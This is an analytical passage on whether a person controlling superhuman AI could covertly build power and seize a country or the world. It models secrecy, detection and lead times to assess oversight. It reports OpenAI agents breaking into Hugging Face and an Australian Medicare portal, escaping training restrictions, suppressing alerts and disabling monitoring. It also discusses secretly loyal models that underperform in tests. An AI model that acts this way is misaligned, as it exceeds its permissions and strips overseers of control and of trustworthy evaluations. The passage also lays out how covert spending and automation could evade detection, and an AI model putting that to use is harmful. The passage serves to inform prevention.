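So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

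The AI models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and beginners couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the AI often couldn't see what had gone wrong.

The trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, let alone superhuman AI. Its participants had chatbots, not the live camera guidance that Davidson and Hadshar imagine. A controller with money could also hire trained technicians. But the trial left out some of the hardest practical steps, because the researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which an outsider would have to find for himself.

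### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Economists have argued about how these frictions affect the whole economy. They usually define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

Jones thinks sustained growth of that kind is very unlikely. To double productivity every two and a half years, companies would have to keep replacing their equipment and infrastructure, and the owners and workers who lost out would try to stop them. He also expects bottlenecks, because as people get better at making one thing, they spend a larger share of their money on the things they are still bad at making. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but this mattered little to the economy because corn had become so cheap.

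Davidson answered that a lot of growth needs no new infrastructure. AI could provide expert medical, legal and business advice, and guide manual workers in real time. He accepted that political resistance could cause long delays, but thought that if one region let AI automate its economy, others would copy it or fall far behind.

Estimates also differ on how much bottlenecks would limit growth. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, got a fourfold increase. If everyone freed from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu gives an eightfold increase at the same elasticity. The results depend heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI like this.

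Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it (a 10% to 33% chance), partly because countries would have strong military and economic reasons to use the technology. Britain banned exports of important textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same 10% to 33% chance that shortages of land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand will prevent explosive growth. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work.

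Their main argument is that machines and AI workers could produce more machines and AI workers, and also better technology. Growth speeds up in their model if

r + d > 1

where r measures how well research effort raises productivity, and d how much output grows when the stock of machines and AI workers does. If d is 1, doubling that stock doubles output. They take 0.32 for r from past American data, so growth accelerates as long as d is above 0.68.

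The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that the model largely assumes its conclusion. The paper predicts that, without a major breakthrough, r will drift towards zero as ideas become harder to find. If d were 0.9 and r fell to 0.05, growth would slow instead of speeding up. The paper also raises the question of who would buy everything the machines made, though that matters little to a ruler who wants weapons.

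Long-run growth matters less to a controller than to an economist. Jones told Davidson that 30% growth seemed more plausible if it lasted only for a limited period, such as a decade, and a decade is longer than most plans to seize power would need. Erdil and Besiroglu add that military strength, energy use and chip production could grow explosively even if world output didn't. But even during rapid growth, a controller could fail because the only company that made a part he needed had sold it to someone else.

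## Would the build-up be noticed and stopped?

A controller who orders machinery and waits for permits gives other people time to find out what he is doing. To stop him, others have to notice the build-up and understand its purpose, and somebody with enough authority has to act before he finishes. Success at one of these steps doesn't guarantee the next. In 2014, researchers reported that some Volkswagen diesel cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in laboratory tests. American regulators knew about the gap for more than a year but didn't understand its cause until Volkswagen admitted, in September 2015, that its software was cheating the tests.

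### What a build-up gives away

A large project leaves signs with many people who have no loyalty to the controller.

| Sign | Who sees it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Banks, auditors, tax authorities | Investment in a new business |
| Purchases | Makers of chips, machine tools and robot parts | A growing company |
| Electricity use | The local utility | A data centre |
| Construction | Neighbours, planning officials, satellite operators | A factory or warehouse |
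| Staff | Employees, recruiters, former colleagues | Secrecy about a new product |
| Foreign supplies | Customs and export-licence officials | Ordinary trade |

These signs grow with the project. Ten AI servers at full load use roughly 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes, which no utility would find unusual. But environmental groups soon complained about the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis.

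Most of these signs reveal a project's size but not its purpose. A warehouse robot and a robot guard may differ only in their software, which a purchase order wouldn't show. Forethought therefore recommends judging a factory by what it could produce, whatever its owner intends. If a plant for general-purpose robots could quickly and discreetly switch to making weapons, it would come under closer oversight from the start. Such a rule would catch a build-up earlier, but it would also cover many honest robot makers, who would probably lobby against it.

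### Removing the people who could talk

Forethought accepts that nobody can build a serious military force in secret today, because it takes many people a long time. It argues that AI could reduce both the time and the number of people needed. A single AI project might put more thinking into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines also did the physical work, there would be no human workers to report the project.

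Simple arithmetic shows how much the number of people matters. If each participant has a chance q of leaking the secret, and they decide independently, the secret survives among n people with probability

P = (1 − q)^n

| Participants | Secret survives if each has a 5% chance of leaking | Secret survives if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

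If each participant had a 5% chance of leaking the secret, replacing 95 of 100 participants with machines would raise the chance of keeping it from 0.6% to 77%, even if the remaining five were no more loyal than before.

But participants don't decide independently, because they share a workplace, a leader and a view of what they are doing. Suppose half of all such groups are close-knit, and each member has a 1% chance of leaking, while the other half are uneasy, and each member has a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a group of 100 keeps its secret rises from 0.6% to 18%, almost entirely because of the close-knit groups. The formula also assumes that any leak exposes the group. In practice, officials may ignore one anonymous tip but find it much harder to ignore three that agree.

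The 5% is only an illustration, and the true rate probably depends most on whether people think they are doing something wrong. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes studied three exposed secrets, including the mass surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency. Using assumptions that favoured the conspirators, he estimated that each person had about a four-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret each year. The American air force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988, although many people worked on it. They believed they were protecting a lawful defence programme, whereas someone who realises that he is helping to overthrow his government has much better reasons to talk.

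A project that no longer needs people inside it would still deal with outside banks, utilities and suppliers, which could notice the build-up. Secrecy would also be harder because fully automated factories come last. The controller would first need human workers to build the robots, and those workers would remember what they had built after machines replaced them. Forethought's claim is most convincing for weapons that a company designs and makes inside an industry it has already automated, but the company would probably have to build that industry in public.

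Forethought suggests that developers configure AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. This might catch an employee or official who misused a company's standard model, but a chief executive with his own unmonitored copy could have that behaviour trained out of it.

### Small and secret, or large and open

A covert build-up has to stay small. Suppose that each $1 million of secret spending independently carries a 0.1% chance of prompting a serious investigation. The rate is invented, but at any constant rate, the chance of an investigation rises with total spending.

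| Secret spending | Chance that nobody investigates |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 99% |
| $100 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | 37% |
| $10 billion | About 1 in 22,000 |

On these numbers, a controller could probably hide the purchase of 3,000 robots at $30,000 each, enough to replace a few battalions if such robots could fight. He could not hide an army as large as America's. The risk of being noticed also depends on what he buys, because a single order for a machine that only one company makes may attract more attention than thousands of orders for ordinary computers.

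An overt build-up can be as large as investors or taxpayers will fund, but it works only if the state doesn't intervene. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company raises trillions of dollars, and classes it as "rapid, secret build-out", yet nearly everything happens in the open. Investors know about the money, and anyone can see the factories and robots. Only the last step, when the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons, is sudden.

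The chief executive takes that step because the government tries to break up his company. A government that waits until a company dominates industry may therefore provoke the seizure of power it fears. If it acts earlier, it has to justify restraining a company that may have broken no law.

Ordinary competition law would be too slow to stop such a build-up. The American government sued the telephone company AT&T in November 1974 to break it up, and the break-up took effect in January 1984. Over those nine years, a company that doubled its factories every year would end up with about 500 times as many.

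### Government power over a company

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first organisation to build AI as capable as people could end up governing the world. It compares a private company, a project led by one government and a project shared by several, and judges the company least likely to succeed. The company's government starts with far more hard power and can monitor what the company does. Once the company is clearly becoming extremely powerful, the government can take control of it by force or threaten to. Forethought expects that a government would intervene, and that this would lead to a hastily arranged government project.

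The argument also applies to a chief executive who wants to rule only his own country. He would have to defeat the state that licenses his buildings, taxes his profits and can arrest him. But the argument assumes that officials know when the company is becoming dangerous, and they may not.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders could easily miss a company's build-up of power. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it and see how fast AI is improving. They can't test models that the company uses only internally, which may include its best. Suppose the methods for training AI now become three times as efficient each year, and using AI to do the research raises that to nine times. The company would then make a year's progress in six months, and its products might not reveal the change. The paper recommends that companies tell selected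 officials what their internal systems can do, perhaps in exchange for better access to energy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, but the developers write both the assessments and the summaries. Forethought adds that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests, so even an honest employee might report the wrong result.

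A company could hide its software's capabilities more easily than its factories. A government that knew nothing about the company's best model could still count its robots. But it might hesitate to intervene, because its own ministries depended on the company or because politicians disagreed about whether the danger was real. The note on world government allows for this when it says that a project with a large enough advantage could dominate unless others restrained it quickly.

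American officials have quick legal tools, such as the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Seizing a whole company would be harder to defend in court. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. That might still be enough time to disarm a company, if officials knew what to look for.

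### How long detection took in 2026

OpenAI's experimental agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in mid-2026. Nobody at the company had told them to, and no one was trying to seize power. The incidents are still useful because the date of each stage, from the break-in to the official response, is public. The table counts days from the start of each incident.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
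|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July | 19 June |
| Somebody noticed | Within days | By day 54 |
| OpenAI told the victim | About day 10 | Day 83 |
| The public learned of it | Day 5 | Day 97 |
| Officials began asking questions publicly | About week 3 | Day 97 |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected the intrusion on its own and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company still didn't know who was responsible when it went to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible.

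Outsiders could not see the earliest signs. OpenAI later said that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's full account came out on 26 August, with a 91-page independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

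The Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a government address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

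Of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown, 83 passed before the government received any message. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an inquiry would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

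These delays could understate or overstate how long a government would take to respond to a build-up. OpenAI reported the Medicare incident itself, which a plotter would not do. But a new factory is far easier to see than an agent's brief visit to a website, and Australian officials rated the breach as low impact, so they had no reason to treat it as an emergency.

A three-month delay matters more the faster the controller's industry is growing. In the 92 days it took for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office, a stock of factories that doubled every year would grow by 19%. If it doubled every four months, the fast end of Binder's central estimate for cheap robot labour, it would grow by about 69%. If it doubled every 16 days, like his lightweight solar power system, it would grow 54-fold. Governments this slow could probably still catch an industrial build-up in its early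 stages, but not in its later ones.

A company that notices a problem quickly may still be slow to stop it. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions during training. California alleges that the company detected this within minutes but that training continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

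### What investigators could compel

American officials first responded with letters. Around the start of August, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely. The letter did not itself force the company to do any of this (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation with a letter dated 9 September, 60 days after the breach began (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

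California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the breach. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, refused to give details of every incident it knew about, and had made 27 of them public by the time of the lawsuit. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations, and the reported losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks.

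Even the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. The state had legal power to demand documents but no independent way to count incidents inside the company. The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's own account that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An inspector who relied on the company's logs would have missed anything the logs didn't record.

The penalties alone would hardly deter a large company. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every five minutes in the third quarter. A court could count violations differently and reach a much higher figure. The state's request for an injunction matters more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models,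 but only after hearing the case.

### When the controller runs the state

Even if governments can restrain companies, that offers little protection against a head of state. *AGI and World Government* says that the same constraints don't bind a government-led project, because the government that would monitor it and step in also owns it. Opponents at home would have to rely on legislators, courts and officials, and perhaps on pressure from other countries.

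A head of state can also keep some secrets legally. American law allows the defence secretary to limit reports on the most sensitive military programmes to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee in Congress. Forethought worries that a head of state could abuse military procurement to build a personal guard. The few legislators who knew of such a programme might see only its official purpose, and secrecy rules would stop them from asking outside experts what else it could do.

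The controller may also be able to remove the people who watch him. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and abuse inside federal agencies. That September, a federal judge ruled that firing the eight who sued was illegal, but did not reinstate them.

To make this harder, Forethought recommends giving information about the most advanced AI to legislators from every major party, independent auditors and many of the developers' own employees. Some of them would probably notice if a president ordered robots that answered only to him. They would then have to persuade a court or a legislature to stop him while he presented the order as ordinary defence policy.

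## Would the lead over rivals last long enough?

Superhuman AI helps its controller obtain money, allies and machines only while other people have nothing comparable. Once a rival company sells an equally good system, customers can switch to it, officials can use it to check the controller's advice, and other manufacturers can plan and bid as well as he can. A controller who needs two years to build up his strength, but whose AI is only six months ahead of the next developer's, will spend the last eighteen months competing with equals.

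How long a lead the controller needs depends on his goal. Researchers have calculated this most fully for the very ambitious goal of one company outgrowing the rest of the world.

### One company against the world

Davidson attempts this calculation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A company has a monopoly on the best AI and tries to own more than half of the world's productive physical capital before anyone catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of it, far too much to buy. Davidson generously assumes that the company has already acquired $1 trillion of its own and then has nine months left. If its capital doubles every T months, then after t months it has

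K = K₀ × 2^(t/T)

where K₀ is what it started with. Doubling every month would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion in nine months. The table shows what happens at slower rates.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |
| Four months | $4.8 trillion | 2.9 years |
| Two months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| One month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |

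Davidson estimates that the doubling time will be about a year soon after AI can do all human work. He called the company's success plausible but unlikely, both because of that estimate and because the company would need a strong monopoly and a government that didn't intervene.

He later added a note saying that he had started counting the company's lead too early. The company's AI would keep improving throughout the software intelligence explosion, and rivals would match it only after the explosion ended. By then the company would have better AI and more experience with robots, so very fast doubling was more plausible than he had first thought. In an online discussion he described what might be the most likely version, in which the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot stock that doubles every month and then faster, though he still expected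 the company to fail.

That version depends heavily on the assumption that growth speeds up ("and then faster"). Doubling every month turns $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months. If the doubling time instead halves after every three doublings, the company passes $400 trillion in about five and a half months. The only evidence for such a speed-up comes from experience curves in other industries.

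The calculation also omits factors that would make the goal harder or easier to reach. The rest of the world would keep building during those months, which would raise the target. But a company with far better AI might use each factory so much more productively that it wouldn't need half of them.

### Half a century in six months

Kokotajlo thinks a short lead would be worth much more than this, because he looks mainly at technology. In his exchange with Davidson, he argued that over the past century or so, a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, would have let a small country beat a large one. If AI made everything happen about 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would be equivalent to a 50-year one. He asked readers to imagine Israel's armed forces fighting the American forces of 50 years earlier.

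The comparison works only if factories speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in 2019, suggesting that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. A reader objected that Germany's forces would have collapsed without the international trade they relied on. A company with designs 50 years ahead of everyone else's would have the same problem if nobody could yet make the parts.

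Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his 2019 argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company that is 100 inventions ahead of a rival making 100 a year has a one-year lead. If public discoveries and better tools let the rival make 10,000 a year, it needs less than four days to make the same 100 inventions. A leader therefore keeps its lead in time only if it makes much of the progress itself and keeps the results secret. His newer argument assumes roughly this, with most of the progress happening inside one company's data centres.

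Davidson ended the exchange by listing the main points on which their conclusions depended.

| Question | Davidson's view | Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|
| How far would the software intelligence explosion go? | It has to run out eventually, and rivals could then catch up | It would probably overlap with the industrial explosion |
| How fast would industry be growing by then? | It is hard to know whether capital would double in under three months | Fast enough for the leader to pass half of useful world output |
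| How long would the leader be alone? | Perhaps only months, unless it sabotaged others | The leader would find ways to hold rivals back |
| Who would profit from trade? | Suppliers such as ASML, and foreign governments, might keep a large share | The leader would take nearly everything that mattered |

They disagreed less about how much better the leader's AI would be. Davidson estimated that after a fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He was unsure how quickly the leading company could turn that advantage into physical things.

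### Leads in 2026

Leads in AI are now short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. These changes seem to include companies overtaking their own models, so companies probably lead for somewhat longer than models do.

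Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months, or eight points on the index, in the first part of 2026. But the best models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress rather than four. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag had grown slightly from about three months in October 2025.

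The lag is longer for some skills a controller would want. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that such models were six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

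These comparisons mostly cover models that companies have released or announced. A company that kept a much better model to itself would have a longer lead than the index shows. But judging by the leads of 2026, the nine months in Davidson's calculation would be an unusually long lead for a company.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The same seven-week lead would mean a much larger gap in capability if AI research sped up. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points on the index. At ten times that pace, it would be about 19 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out two years apart.

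AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. But Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models on feedback about their results. People could have made those improvements without much help from AI.

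Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI were making AI research faster and faster, we would expect it to curve upwards. AI companies say that their models do a growing share of their research and programming, so either that help is still too small to show or it only makes up for research getting harder. Demirer and colleagues found that AI helped the programmers they studied write far more code but release only slightly more software, which may explain the lack of acceleration.

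This evidence counts against a rapid acceleration before late 2026, but it can't rule one out later. The index has no natural unit, so equal rises in points may not mean equal rises in research ability. An acceleration could also begin suddenly once AI can do the last tasks that researchers still do themselves.

### How a leader could stay ahead

Buying up chips is one of the simplest ways for a company to lengthen its lead. Forethought suggests that a company with clearly better AI could acquire most of the world's AI computing power, because its demonstrations would attract more investment and its software would get more out of each chip. Rivals would then have too few chips to catch up, even if they knew how the leader's AI worked. Kokotajlo imagined Israel six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's computing power, and conceded that the United States, with more than ten times as much,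 would probably catch up quite fast.

The leader could also lobby the government for rules that only it could meet, or for a merger of rival projects to compete with China. Kokotajlo thinks the details of such a merger might quietly give the most advanced company's AI and managers control of the combined computing power. A politician could support the merger for national security reasons without wanting to help any one chief executive.

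Sabotage would be riskier. A company with superhuman AI might be able to disrupt its rivals secretly, but if investigators traced the attack, the government would have a reason to seize the company.

Secrecy is cheaper, but the company loses sales. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think with. Davidson says that even this made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers a company sells, or buy its robots and take them apart. A company can refuse such sales more easily than a country can, because a single management decides, while a country would have to restrain hundreds of competing exporters.

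### How rivals catch up

Kokotajlo doubts that copying would keep up with faster invention. If engineers need a year to reverse-engineer a new product, a leader moving 100 times as fast will have replaced it long before they finish. He also expects fewer leaks once AI does the research, since spies would have hardly any human researchers left to recruit.

Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. They might rent the leader's own system or use a rival's slightly older one, and copying should be at least as easy to speed up as inventing, because the copier starts with clues. Davidson has the better case if rivals stay only months behind, as they are today, unless those months separate AI that can run research by itself from AI that can't, which would make Kokotajlo's argument stronger.

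People can carry ideas between companies without copying any files. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and started their company in 2021, and by the third quarter of 2026 it apparently had considerably more revenue than OpenAI. But stolen information doesn't always remove a lead quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, and it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

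### When a whole country leads

A head of state could start with a much larger share of the world economy than any company has. Forethought argues that a leading country might not even need a faster doubling time than its rivals, because growth itself may accelerate as an economy gets bigger. It uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one country or alliance produces 60 units a year, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001. They begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years the larger economy produces 600 units and the smaller one 100, so its share has risen from 60% to 86%. A year later it is 93%. The equation soon breaks down, because it predicts infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year, but it shows how an initial majority could turn into dominance.

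The United States produces only about a quarter of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar change would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson's main reason for doubt is that rivals could copy the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping foreign manufacturers build robots. Other countries would then have the robots and much of the knowledge needed to make more. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, and Davidson thinks American voters and companies might object to making themselves and other democracies poorer.

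A large economy also doesn't guarantee that rivals will obey. As one critic told Davidson, America's economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons help North Korea resist American demands. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but thought a big enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

### Rivals who refuse to wait

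Foreign governments may not give a leader time to use its advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept that rival's permanent dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The threat alone might persuade countries not to seek a monopoly.

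They think a leader would struggle to protect itself. Building large data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Any worried rival government could also attack during construction. If three governments each independently had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack would be about 66%.

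Governments have both used and rejected preventive force. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Governments may hesitate even when the danger is obvious, since attacking a nuclear power could start a war. A secret software breakthrough is also much harder to see than a reactor. A government might need months to decide, by which time the AI's controller could have copied it to many other places.

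The threat of foreign attack works better against someone who wants to dominate the world than against someone who wants to rule one country. Foreign governments might not notice a president who used AI to weaken his own courts, or might not care enough to risk a war. He could even use an attack to justify emergency powers.

### Seizing one country

Seizing a single country may require a far smaller lead than outgrowing the world, because most of the assets needed already exist there. A company trying to outgrow the world would have to multiply $1 trillion of capital about 400 times. Someone taking over a state needs to stay ahead only of the people who could stop him, and only until he controls the institutions they would use to do it.

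Many of those people can't speed up much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold speedup in technological change to change at today's pace with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Courts and legislatures would still need time to hear evidence, debate and vote. A lead of a few months might therefore achieve more against them than against another AI company. But the controller would face some of the same delays whenever his plan depended on persuading someone or getting a court ruling.

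A controller who took power could extend his lead by seizing other companies' chips, banning competing models and stopping exports that helped foreigners catch up. Forethought lists a coup as one way the United States might become coordinated enough to outgrow the rest of the world, since a small group with obedient AI could block sales that ordinary politics would allow.

A head of state depends least on having the world's best AI. He still has his office and budget when a foreign company catches up, and he may be able to deny his domestic opponents advanced AI with an order like the one that withdrew Claude Fable 5.

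A chief executive needs his lead to last until the government depends on his company, which could take much longer than seven weeks. In Kastner's scenario, he needs well over a year, far more than OpenBrain's initial lead, and he gets that long only because the government merges his rivals' projects into his own. If AI secretly loyal to him were already inside military systems, that loyalty could outlast his lead, but other companies' AI might by then be good enough to find it.

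An outsider who stole the best AI would have no lead over its owner, who would keep improving it. His lead over everyone else would also shrink unless he could improve his copy. If open-weight models kept catching up at their current pace, anyone could download an equally good model within about four to seven months. In seven months, $1,000 that doubled every month would grow to only $128,000.
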